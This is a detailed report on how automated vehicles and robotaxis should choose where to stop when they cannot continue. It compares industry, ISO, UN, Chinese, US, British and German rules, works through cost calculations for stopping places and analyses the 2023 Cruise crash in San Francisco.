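Other researchers judge a stop by its risk. Stolte and colleagues, cited by Brettin and colleagues, use the term "safe state" only for a state without unreasonable risk. By that definition, a minimal risk condition whose risk is above the accepted threshold is not a safe state, even if the car had no better option. *Automated vehicles* (2026) similarly accepts that a system may choose the least risky manoeuvre available and still end in an unacceptable position, which gives it a strong reason to rejoin traffic or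 reach a shoulder.

A threshold avoids arguments about who owns the brake actuator, and it allows the same in-lane stop to be acceptable on a quiet street but not on a freeway. But somebody has to set it, and if it is based only on crashes, it leaves out the passengers on the blocked tram. Tandon and colleagues object to an assumption behind the whole concept, that moving less makes a vehicle less likely to cause an accident.

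### The industry case for stopping in the path of travel

The fullest industry defence of in-lane stops is the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), which distinguishes two kinds of fallback stop. In "park vehicle", the car leaves the driving lane and parks. In "stop-in-path", it makes a controlled stop in its lane. The consortium prefers parking whenever the car can do it, but insists that stopping in the lane must sometimes count as a valid minimal risk condition.

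Most of its examples are uncontroversial. A car with a broken axle cannot reach the kerb. On a one-way road with an obstruction ahead and no usable shoulder, a car can only wait until somebody clears the way or the fleet operator deals with it. After a crash, damage may keep a car from moving. The table compares some of the consortium's cases with the result Smith's test would probably give.

| Situation | Consortium | Smith's test |
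|---|---|---|
| Broken axle | Valid stop | Valid, because the vehicle prevents anything better |
| Road blocked or flooded, no usable shoulder | Valid stop | Valid, because the road prevents anything better |
| Reserve power runs low before a car in stop-and-go traffic can reach the roadside | Valid stop | Unclear, since traffic is part of the road but the size of the reserve is a design choice |
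| Several redundant sensors contradict one another | Valid stop | Failure, if a shoulder was free |
| An insect swarm disables several sensors at once | Failure mitigation, because the system can no longer act | Failure, much like the deer strike |

The consortium and Smith therefore agree about broken vehicles and blocked roads. They disagree mainly about faults in the automated driving system. The consortium asks whether the system can still make a controlled stop, while Smith asks whether a working system would have done better.

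The paper is inconsistent about stops made because a passenger pressed an emergency button, for example during a fire in the cabin. It states that such a stop does not count as a minimal risk condition, but its summary describes stops in all the listed conditions as valid, including this one. The consortium labelled the paper as interim work and asked standards bodies to develop criteria for when a car that has tried and failed to park may stop in its path instead.

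One of its design requirements, which is hard to dispute, is that a car should always keep enough sensing, steering, braking and power in reserve to make a controlled stop, even during a fallback that is going wrong. A car capable of about 120 km/h, for instance, needs enough stored power to brake from that speed and a way to stay still afterwards without continued power. Smith would hardly object, since he too wants a damaged car to do the best it can. Under both views, a car must be able to stop in its lane as a last resort.

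The list doesn't include a working car stopping on a road that other drivers are using normally. The consortium calls its cases samples, so the omission doesn't prove that it would reject such a stop. But cases such as a broken axle don't justify a working car stopping beside traffic cones. To justify an in-lane stop at a confusing junction, a company would have to show that the software could not safely have driven the car to the kerb, and explain why.

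### ISO's types of stop

ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (July 2024), is the closest thing to a technical standard for fallback stops. It applies to cars and other light vehicles at automation levels 3 to 5 and sorts minimal risk manoeuvres by where the vehicle ends up.

| Type of stop | What the car does | Does Part 1 set requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes roughly in a straight line | Yes |
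| In-lane stop | Brakes while steering to stay in its lane | Yes |
| Road shoulder stop | Leaves the lane and stops on the shoulder | No, it only classifies this type |

The difference between a straight stop and an in-lane stop matters on a bend. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 32 metres to stop. If it brakes in a straight line on a curve with a 100-metre radius, it ends up about 5 metres off its path, more than the width of a lane. At 20 km/h it stops in about 5 metres and ends up only about 13 centimetres off. A straight stop may therefore be tolerable for a slow shuttle but dangerous for a car taking a curve at speed.

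ISO's standard sets requirements for braking, detection, speed and where the car stops in both types, and includes tests of the basic manoeuvre. The car should choose the type that best reduces the risk given its own condition and the traffic. It may change type partway through, for example by stopping in its lane if it finds the shoulder blocked.

Under the ISO standard, the car should aim to stop in the safest achievable way rather than as soon as possible. The standard also accepts that a car may break a traffic rule to reduce the risk, for example by stopping in its lane. ISO therefore agrees with the consortium on the central dispute, that an in-lane stop can be a proper fallback.

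The standard does not cover how a system detects a failure or decides to start the manoeuvre. ISO explains that there are too many possible cases and that the industry has not agreed how to classify them. As a result, a car that starts the manoeuvre at every misplaced cone and a car that starts it only after a serious fault could both meet the stopping requirements.

Another limit, which affects robotaxis more directly, is that ISO's manoeuvre begins only when the system cannot continue driving. A system that can keep driving may stop temporarily within its operational design domain without starting a fallback. When a Waymo waits at a dark traffic light for an agent's answer, its parts are working, it is inside its domain and it is meant to drive on afterwards. That looks more like a temporary stop than a fallback. If so, the requirements on where the car ends up would not apply, however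 long it waited.

Companies also have a practical reason to prefer that reading. Under the standard, a system that has started a minimal risk manoeuvre cannot return to normal driving automatically, so a car that went into fallback at every doubtful junction would need outside help each time. The standard's scope sets no time limit after which a temporary stop becomes a fallback. Smith's argument about human drivers would still apply to a long stop, because it does not depend on what the company calls it.

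### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

In parts of the UN texts, "mitigated" replaced "minimal" only late in the drafting. In May 2026, *ADS* (2026), a UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) list of corrections to the draft, proposed changing "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one annex. In December 2025, Smith wrote that the term in SAE's taxonomy might soon change in the same way, a change he called unfortunate.

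An official reason for the change is hard to find, but the most likely one is accuracy. "Minimal" suggests the lowest achievable risk, while SAE's definition only requires a lower risk. A car that stops in a live lane with its hazard lights on has probably mitigated the risk of driving on blind, but its risk may still be far from minimal if there was a car park ten metres ahead.

The new name fits the existing definition better and is easier to satisfy. "Minimal" implies a comparison with other places the car could have stopped, whereas "mitigated" implies a comparison only with not stopping. A critic could therefore have used the old word against a company whose car stopped in a bad place. Smith has spent years trying to add a comparison with other stopping places, which may be why he regrets the change.

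### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving with matching technical requirements. They differ in how they take effect:

- UN Regulation No. 185 comes under an agreement of 1958, in which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals.
- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under an agreement of 1998, which leaves each country to write the requirements into its own law.

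In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. But Regulation No. 185 cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, because the United Nations set a six-month objection period.

The United States belongs to the 1998 agreement. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member is expected to begin incorporating all or part of a global regulation and must give written notice if it finds that it cannot. The vote therefore placed no immediate duty on a robotaxi company in San Francisco.

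The texts give more weight to a manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in service than to pass/fail criteria, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Whether a particular in-lane stop is acceptable will therefore depend heavily on the manufacturer's argument and whether the approval authority accepts it.

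The drafts' provisions on where to stop distinguish two kinds of automated driving feature. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a guide from a vehicle security company, explains that ADSF-1 needs a person ready to take over, while ADSF-2 does not. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat falls under ADSF-2. In April 2026 SAE objected to draft guidance suggesting that ADSF-2 could meet a lower standard. Its comment, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), states that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving the operational design domain.

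That is closer to Smith's floor than SAE's own definition is, but it is still weaker. A duty to "aim" for a safe location allows for failure. The sentence also covers only exits from the domain, and a car that cannot interpret a rearranged junction may still be inside its domain.

A separate comment from SAE, *ADS* (2026), dated 26 April, reveals a larger gap in the draft rules. Manufacturers must report a system's "failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition when necessary", but SAE notes that this does not require a report when the car achieves the condition in an unsafe place. SAE adds that the regulation does not define an unsafe stop location. Manufacturers also don't have to report a stop under this heading if it succeeds but leads to conflicts with other road users. SAE seems to have raised this to keep the reporting list within the regulation's wording rather than to ask for a stricter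 rule.

Suppose one car loses power and rolls to rest without completing its fallback, while another makes a controlled stop just beyond a blind bend. On SAE's reading, only the first event is reportable, even if the second car is in more danger. The 1,593 long stops during San Francisco's power cut would show the same problem, because every car did stop and so none of those events would obviously count as a failure to stop. A collision or other serious event could still trigger a report under a different heading.

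SAE's comments concern the spring drafts. UNECE's summary of the final changes mentions amended fallback requirements, so the adopted wording may differ in detail from those drafts. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal of 30 April, recommended deleting an explanation of how the two kinds of feature would handle fallback, because the working group had not fully explored the differences.

The rules could still restrict bad stops in other ways. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, noted that the draft covered "avoidance of unreasonable disruption to traffic flow". Deciding what counts as unreasonable is difficult. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes confirming that a car may join from a slip road, slow for traffic lights or wait at an unprotected turn, even though others may have to adjust their speed. Guidance is needed more for harder cases, such as a five-minute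 halt beside a row of cones.

The draft also measures the system against a "competent and careful human driver". Applied to fallback stops, this benchmark could largely serve the same purpose as Smith's floor, since such a driver would not normally sit in a live lane because a junction looked unfamiliar. Consumer Reports warned that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. It also wanted US crash and incident reports to state the miles driven, whether the car had started a fallback stop, and whether it had used remote assistance. With those details, a regulator could begin to work out how often fallback stops go wrong.

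Work on the open questions has begun. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper from September 2026 on how to define a mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risk and what a manufacturer must do afterwards. The paper's reasons for entering the condition include collisions, faults, exits from the domain and a person's failure to take over. Another British paper, from October, sets out possible requirements for what a system does when expected remote support does not arrive, as happened at San Francisco's dark junctions. Official guidance on the rules is also in progress and could be adopted in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

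### China's order of preference, and the missing US standard

China's binding national standard, GB 44721:2026, ranks stopping places more explicitly. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a level 3 system must be able to change lanes during its fallback and must aim to stop safely at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A level 4 system must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

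This resembles Smith's floor, but the two differ on the deer strike. The Chinese rule depends on how severe the failure is, and losing critical sensors is severe, so the rule would probably allow a stop in the lane. Smith would count that stop as a failure of the system. The two differ less on confusing streets, because the Chinese wording offers little excuse for staying in the lane if nothing has failed.

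The United States has no equivalent national requirement. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and tests for them, and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. The agency has also begun updating its voluntary guidance and may add chapters on emergency responders, roadworks and remote assistance. It is accepting comments on those topics until July 2027. For now, state rules are the most likely to affect a robotaxi that stops badly.

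### Who must respond, and who pays

Obstruction laws cannot work in the usual way when a car has no driver to move it or receive a ticket. California, Britain and Germany all place the duties on companies or their staff, but some define those duties more precisely than others.

California's AB 1777, in force since July 2026, is the most specific about time. According to Asche (2026) in *Autonomous Vehicles*, it requires that police be able to contact a remote operator through the car, and that a manufacturer be able to guide its vehicles away from a restricted area within two minutes of an emergency request.

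The Austin shooting happened in another state, but it shows how quickly emergency services would have to send a request for a two-minute rule to help. The Waymo blocked the ambulance about eight minutes after the first emergency call. To clear the street by then, somebody would have had to define the area and send the request within about six minutes of that call, while the response to a mass shooting was only beginning. The rule also applies only to areas that emergency services want cleared, so it sets no deadline for moving a car that is merely blocking a bus.

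A second Californian law, SB 1246, goes further. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 30 September and that most requirements start on 1 July 2028. Companies will need local incident technicians who can attend in person, and will have to notify local governments of system-wide failures. Local authorities will be able to penalise companies for blocking emergency operations. In the earlier formula, this penalty raises S, the cost of stopping, for a company that had left out the harm to others. It does so only for emergencies, and only if the company adjusts its planner or staffing to reflect the penalty.

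Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between two kinds of company. An authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives. When nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey and must deal with problems such as a breakdown. Regulators can fine either company and order it to correct its conduct or provide redress. The Act does not set a limit in minutes for clearing a stopped car, and much of the detail will come in regulations that the government has yet to bring into force.

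The Act also requires a statement of safety principles. National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026) lists ten in the June draft. They would require a car to behave predictably, respond safely to instructions from emergency services, recognise its own limits and have a suitable strategy for when it might exceed them. The overall standard, as in the UN text, is that of a careful and competent human driver. As listed there, none of the ten ranks the places where a car may stop.

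German law defines the stop itself in more detail. The Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, describes a minimal risk condition as a standstill at the safest possible place, with the hazard lights on, that gives the greatest possible safety to passengers and others in the traffic situation. "Safest possible" allows a stop in the lane if there is nowhere better, but it requires comparing places. Neither SAE's definition nor the word "mitigated" includes that requirement.

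The Act also covers a situation common on narrow streets, where the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to pass a parked van. The car must then enter the minimal risk condition and propose possible manoeuvres to its technical supervisor, a person who oversees it from elsewhere. German law therefore requires a stop in some places where a human driver would probably break the rule and a Waymo in San Francisco might now do so too.

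Once the car has stopped, the supervisor must contact the passengers and take the necessary steps to protect traffic "without undue delay", the usual German legal wording for prompt action. This is more flexible than a two-minute deadline and harder to enforce. The vehicle's keeper, usually the operating company, is liable for injuries and damaged property even if nobody was at fault, but this liability generally doesn't cover a driver who has only lost half an hour behind the car.

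These general laws may matter less than the permits issued under them. *Automated Driving Roles*, Newly Possible's comparison of the roles in different legal systems, notes that the conditions attached to an approval can be as important as the legislation. A city or ministry could use these conditions to specify how soon a technician must arrive, or which tram lines a stopped car must never block, without waiting for SAE or the UN to agree on a definition.

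## Choosing where to stop, and when to keep moving

Standards and laws mostly describe what makes a stop good. They give less guidance on how a car should choose a stop in the few seconds it may have, or when it should avoid stopping. When its software cannot work out a junction, a car with no faults can usually continue slowly, take another route, reverse, pull over, or stop in its lane.

Continuing slowly helps only if a closer look could resolve the uncertainty. The car can take another route only if it has not yet passed the turning, and it can reverse only while the road behind is clear, which may last only until the next car arrives. Pulling over requires free space at the roadside. The car can nearly always stop in its lane, but other people suffer much of the disruption.

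*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) arranges similar options in a "fallback ladder" for a robot that has run out of acceptable actions. The robot first brakes to a stop, using a manoeuvre its designers checked in advance, then backs up a short way to the last position where it had an acceptable action. If it is still stuck, it searches again with more candidate plans, and as a last resort it asks a person to take over remotely.

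Reversing would suit a car that has just turned into a street like Elder Street in London, because its last good position may be only a few metres behind. But if the car stops before comparing its options, a queue may form behind it before it can reverse. If there is time, it should compare its options while it is still moving.

The same paper recommends that developers report how often a robot reaches each step of the ladder, alongside its collision rate, because a robot can avoid collisions by stopping all the time.

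### A procedure for choosing a stop

A planner could choose between these options as follows:

1. Check which sensors, brakes and steering functions still work, and whether the car has hit anything.
2. List the places the car could reach, using the prior map and live sensor data. These might include lay-bys, loading bays, side streets, gaps between parked cars and the current lane.
3. Remove any place the car can no longer reach safely, and any place where it must not stand if it has a choice, such as a railway crossing or the exit of a fire station.
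4. Score the remaining places by the harm expected on the way there and while the car stands there. Score continuing slowly and taking another route in the same way.
5. Drive towards the best option, with an immediate stop always in reserve.
6. Recheck the scores on the way. If a van takes the loading bay, go to the next-best place, but don't switch for a tiny improvement.
7. Keep checking after the car has stopped, because the best place to wait may change.

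A car can prepare its list of possible stopping places before anything goes wrong. *Precautionary Planning of Minimal Risk Maneuvers* (2023), a patent application, describes a system that monitors the distance to the planned end of its operational design domain. When that distance falls below a set value, the system assesses the shoulders, emergency stopping areas and spare road width along the remaining stretch. A city robotaxi usually gets no such warning of a confusing junction, so it would have to keep its list up to date throughout the trip.

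A car that has stopped may have to move somewhere safer if conditions get worse. García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, in *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, give the example of a car that stops in severe weather. Before moving again, the car should check whether a failed sensor or a mechanical fault would make the second trip too dangerous.

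### The cost of a stop

The score for a stopping place can take this form:

cost of a stop = A + (R + B) × T

Here A is the risk of getting to the stopping place, R is the risk of a crash during each minute the car stands there, B is the obstruction it causes each minute, and T is the expected wait in minutes. García and colleagues describe a related idea, the "minimal risk event", from BSI, the British standards body. It covers the trigger, the manoeuvre and the final stop together, so that a system doesn't choose a very safe place that is dangerous to reach.

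Suppose a car has stopped in its lane and could still move to an empty shoulder. Moving adds a crash risk of 1 in 10,000. Once there, the car avoids a risk of 1 in 100,000 for each minute that it would otherwise have stood in the lane. If obstruction is left out, moving is better when

T > (1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 100,000) = 10 minutes

For a wait of one minute, moving would add ten times as much risk as it avoids. During the Atlanta floods, a passenger was told that roadside help would take an estimated 54 minutes. For a wait that long, staying in the lane would be more than five times as risky as moving. If a failed side sensor raises the risk of the move to 1 in 1,000, the break-even wait rises to 100 minutes.

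The type of road makes an even larger difference. *Automated vehicles* points out that stationary vehicles are more common on slower roads, so other drivers may be readier for them. In the invented figures used earlier, a stationary car's risk of being hit is 1 in 4,000 per minute in a freeway lane and 1 in 5 million per minute on a residential street. If the move carries the same risk, the break-even wait would be 24 seconds on the freeway and more than eight hours on the residential street.

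Crash risk alone cannot be the right measure, because residents would not accept an eight-hour blockage. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in its vocabulary of automated driving, allows a broader measure because it defines the stop as a way to reduce the risk of "a collision or other loss", while SAE's definition mentions only a crash. A designer could reasonably count a blocked tram as a loss, though BSI's definition doesn't explicitly include it.

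To add obstruction to the score, the designer must decide how much delay is as bad as a crash. Suppose a crash is as bad as delaying other people by a total of a million minutes, or nearly two years. (The earlier examples gave delay far more weight to keep the arithmetic simple.) Holding up one person for a minute then counts the same as a one-in-a-million risk of a crash. The table is for the lane discussed earlier, where moving avoids a crash risk of 1 in 100,000 per minute.

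| People held up while the car is in the lane | Saved per minute by moving | Moving is better after |
|---|---|---|
| None counted | 1 in 100,000 | 10 minutes |
| 10, in queuing cars | 2 in 100,000 | 5 minutes |
| 80, on a tram | 9 in 100,000 | 67 seconds |

An ambulance would need a much higher weight than an ordinary car, because a few minutes can matter far more to a patient than to a commuter.

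The next table uses the same scoring to compare all five options for a car that reaches a junction full of cones. The scores are invented. One point is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash, or an equally bad amount of delay.

| Option | Getting there | Each minute standing | Total if help takes 30 seconds | Total if help takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue slowly through the cones | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
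| Turn off and take another route | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Reverse into a side street | 12 | 1 | 12.5 | 17 |
| Pull into a loading bay | 8 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 9 |
| Stop in the lane | 1 | 9 | 5.5 | 46 |

If help comes in 30 seconds, the in-lane stop has the lowest total, but only by half a point. The estimates could easily be wrong by more than that, and the other route's total stays the same however long help takes. A cautious designer would therefore choose the other route in both cases. If the car has already passed the turning, the loading bay is the better choice for a five-minute wait.

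### Waiting for help that may not come

An average wait can mislead when most answers are quick and a few take very long. Suppose that nine requests in ten get an answer after one minute, and the tenth needs a technician who takes an hour to arrive. The average wait is 6.9 minutes, so under the 10-minute rule from the first example, every car should stay in its lane.

But if a car has waited slightly more than a minute, its request must be the one in ten that needs a technician, so its expected remaining wait is 59 minutes. It should now move to the shoulder if it can. The table compares three policies, again without obstruction.

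| Policy | Extra crash risk per request |
|---|---|
| Always move at once | 10 in 100,000 |
| Always stay in the lane | 6.9 in 100,000 |
| Wait a minute, then move if there is no answer | 2 in 100,000 |

The third policy is the safest because most cars never have to make the riskier move. But the car must be able to reach the shoulder without advice. A car that asked for help because it couldn't tell which lane was open may not be able to do that, and it would have to decide, before it stopped, whether to try. During the San Francisco power cut, a rule like this could have limited how long cars waited for an answer, but some cars in the queue might have had nowhere to go.

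### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

The best-documented case of a driverless car doing harm by trying to clear the lane happened in San Francisco at about 9.29 pm on 2 October 2023. In January 2024, Cruise (2024) sent the state regulator a report on it by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

A driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light and crossed Market Street. A woman was on the far crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her in front of the Cruise car. Police considered the Nissan driver, who then fled, most at fault.

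Exponent reconstructed the next few seconds from the Cruise car's cameras and recorded data:

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits the woman at about 21.7 mph. The Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph. |
| 0.78 seconds before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. |
| 0.25 seconds before | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer slightly right. |
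| 0 | It hits her at about 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 seconds after | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 seconds after | It comes to its first stop, which lasts less than a tenth of a second. |
| 1.83 seconds after | It begins to pull forward with her underneath. |
| 3.8 seconds after | Its traction control reacts because her body is resisting the movement. |
| 5.8 seconds after | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers an immediate stop. |
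| 8.8 seconds after | It comes to rest about 20 feet beyond the first stop. |

The Cruise car probably could not have avoided hitting her. It would have had to begin braking 0.78 seconds before impact, at almost the moment she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It also found that, before the impact, the software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but had not planned for the possibility that the collision would throw her into the Cruise car's lane.

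Exponent reached a different conclusion about the second movement. An attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. The Cruise car drove on because of two errors.

The more important error was that Cruise's software classified a frontal collision as a side impact. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software lost track of her position. The estimated severity of a collision, which depended partly on where the car was hit, determined how the car would stop. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The supposed side impact triggered an "outermost lane stop", which Cruise had designed to take the car out of active traffic.

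The other error was in the map, which had the wrong label for the lane's edge. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it met the location requirement for that kind of stop, but the wrong label made the software reject its position. With a correct label, the car might have stayed there despite the first error.

A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them, and the car had still not recognised that a person was underneath when it finally stopped. It stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the system treated as a fault.

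Tandon and colleagues blame a sudden stop for the additional harm in what appears to be the same crash. Exponent's timeline instead suggests that the pullover caused it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles also judged that the pullover had increased the risk of further injury to the woman.

Cruise then handled the disclosure badly. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged her. When company staff met regulators and city officials that day, they played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but they did not mention it aloud in the key meetings. Connection problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly. Journalists saw a shorter clip that did not include the dragging. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

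Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive the regulators, but it was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. The technical findings are better supported because they come largely from the car's own recordings, though Cruise supplied those too.

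### Why "always clear the lane" is a bad rule

A city that responds to the many reports of blocked roads by requiring every stopped robotaxi to leave the lane at once could put people in danger. The Cruise car was following roughly that rule when it dragged the woman.

The cost formula would have kept the car still if the designers had allowed for the software being wrong. Suppose that after a collision the car estimates a 1% chance that somebody is underneath it. Moving then carries at least a 1 in 100 risk of serious harm. If each minute of standing still is as bad as a 1 in 100,000 risk of serious harm, moving becomes the better choice only when the expected wait exceeds 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. Even blocking a tram would not justify moving, because the break-even wait would still be almost two hours and rescuers would arrive long before then.

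After a collision with a person or an unidentified object, a car should stay put until a camera view, a person at the scene or other good evidence confirms that nobody is underneath. But a rule against moving after any collision would be too strict. When two Waymos touched at low speed on a dead-end street in San Francisco in 2025, the residents could not get out until one of the cars moved. Clear views of both cars could have shown that nobody was between or beneath them.

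Clearing the lane can also cause problems without a collision. *Automated vehicles* gives the example of a faulty car on a motorway that tries to move, swerves into the left lane and stops in an even riskier position. In a city, the space beside the lane may be a cycle lane, as it was at the Cruise crash. A car that has pulled over may also still be in the way. Tandon and colleagues report that during severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over and partly blocked traffic, including near a ramp.

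In *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, Karakaya (2024) describes a more flexible principle from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. As in ISO's standard, the car should choose the lower-risk stop, even if that means stopping in its lane.

### How other drivers cope with a stopping car

Braking in the lane also risks a rear-end collision, because the driver behind needs time to react. If two cars are travelling at the same speed and brake equally hard, they collide when the driver behind takes longer to react than the time gap between them. Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash cites reaction times of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for hazards that drivers expect, and about 2 to 3 seconds for unexpected ones at night. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 42 metres during a three-second reaction, but a driver following one second behind has a gap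 of only about 14 metres.

Brettin and colleagues describe an earlier simulation, by several of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with a human-driven car behind it. The researchers varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted. They concluded that straight-line braking was unsafe under their assumptions, because the probability of a rear-end collision was high even when the car braked no harder than a human driver would.

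Gentle braking can make a large difference if the driver behind can brake harder. Suppose the robotaxi slows at 2 m/s² from 50 km/h and the following driver brakes at 6 m/s². Even if that driver takes three seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 13.5 metres, just under the 14 metres available. This may help explain why Waymo's crash record shows no large excess of rear-end injuries on city streets, though the published figures don't include how hard its cars were braking.

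A car can also leave the lane before slowing down. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) compares the two approaches in a simulated line of automated vehicles, one of which develops a fault and has to park on the shoulder. The faulty vehicle starts to brake either as soon as it receives the instruction to park or only after it has left the lane. Braking later avoids disrupting the vehicles behind, but it requires a longer stretch of shoulder. From 90 km/h, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 104 metres to stop, so any vehicle already parked within that distance would be a hazard.

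Karakaya ran four linked studies of how people respond to fallback manoeuvres. The first was a video survey, and the last assessed whether drivers in the surrounding traffic could keep the situation under control. Across the four studies, drivers preferred different manoeuvres from those the automated vehicles performed, and this mismatch was the main reason people inside the vehicles intervened. Karakaya found that measures such as basing driver support on the traffic in neighbouring lanes could reduce the collision risk in some circumstances.

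People inside the car may also find a sensible stop alarming. In *What Just Happened?*, Cortez, Large and Burnett (2021) put 16 experienced drivers in a simulated level 4 car on a dual carriageway. On the last of three eight-minute drives, while they were absorbed in a tablet game, the car announced that it would make a safe stop in five seconds. It then changed lanes and stopped on the hard shoulder with its controls disabled.

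Some participants reported surprise, panic or anger, and several thought they should have been able to take over. Some held back from intervening because they thought it could make things worse. Most eventually accepted the stop as the safest choice. The study was small, and robotaxi passengers usually aren't expected to drive, but it suggests that a car should explain a fallback while it is happening.

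### Ranking the possible stops

Several proposals rank stopping places so that a car or a regulator can compare them. Smith's early list, described on the Stanford Center for Internet and Society website, starts with stopping in place, followed by an active lane, a narrow or wide shoulder, a car park and a hospital entrance, which would make sense if a passenger had fallen ill.

García and colleagues rank places to stop by risk, based on a 2024 BSI report. From lowest to highest risk, they are designated parking areas, lay-bys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, bus or cycle lanes, and a traffic lane that the stopped car blocks completely. The risk of each also depends on the local geometry, the weather, the traffic, and the passengers or cargo on board.

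Those adjustments matter in a city. A quiet side road ranks below a hard shoulder, but it may be the best stopping place within reach of a confusing junction. Stopping in a cycle lane ranks above blocking the road completely, but it can push cyclists out into traffic. A ranking works best as a starting point for the scores and can't replace them, because it doesn't account for the trip to each place or the length of the wait.

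Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, argue for a hierarchy of stops for a different reason. A manufacturer can limit its safety case to the operational design domain, but the argument holds only if the car has ways to stay inside that domain throughout the trip. Stopping in a minimal risk condition can be one of those ways, because a car that is about to leave its domain can stop first. Different faults leave the car with different abilities, so the hierarchy needs several kinds of stop to cover the various ways a system can degrade.

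Cruise had a hierarchy of this kind, with five degraded states:

| State | What the car can still do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything | Finish the shift, then have a service |
| 2 | Drive within stricter limits | Finish the trip and return for repair |
| 3 | Pull over safely | Stop at the side of the road |
| 4 | Drive briefly on a secondary system | Slow gradually and steer out of high-risk areas such as junctions |
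| 5 | Only stop | Stop quickly in the lane |

The scheme does not require a badly damaged car to search for a parking space. But its states depend on malfunctions, and a car at a rearranged junction may have no malfunction. The table would class that car as fully capable, even though it cannot work out where to go. A robotaxi therefore also needs a ranking for when it cannot interpret the street layout but can still use its sensors and steering to reach a good stop.

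Another limit is that a good hierarchy does not help if the software is wrong about what has happened, as it was in the Cruise crash. The car was not in a degraded state when it hit the woman, and the stop it selected would have been reasonable if the software's assessment of the collision had been correct.

### Places built for stopping

Road designers can also improve the options by building places to stop. García and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with highways, propose two kinds.

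An emergency refuge lane lies outside the hard shoulder and has room for several cars in a line. A car can reach it directly from the shoulder, so it suits a car that cannot go far. Traffic still passes nearby, and the lane may fill up. Some motorways in England already have similar emergency areas, but the researchers describe each as having room for only one vehicle.

A safe harbour is a small parking area away from the main carriageway, for example in the unused space between the exit and entrance ramps of an interchange. It holds more cars and keeps them further from traffic, but a car must be able to drive there. In the formula, it has a lower R and usually a higher A, so it is better for long waits and for cars whose steering and sensors still work well.

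To find out how much space a refuge lane needs, the researchers had three car owners park behind a stationary vehicle. Each driver made ten attempts at each speed (10, 20 and 30 km/h), for a total of 90. The cars were between 4.2 and 4.8 metres long, and the parking lane was 2.7 metres wide. They recorded the time taken, the braking, the gap to the stationary vehicle and the car's position across the lane. The top speed was 30 km/h because a car in trouble should already have slowed on the hard shoulder.

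People drove the cars in these trials, and the cars had no faults. The measurements are useful for setting minimum dimensions, but an automated system with a damaged sensor may need more room.

The angle of the parking bays in a safe harbour affects how easily a car can get out. Radar at the rear corners can detect approaching traffic straight away if the car is parked at a right angle to the aisle. At a shallower angle, the car has to reverse some way before the radar can detect the traffic. Bays angled to make it easy to drive in can therefore be harder to leave without help.

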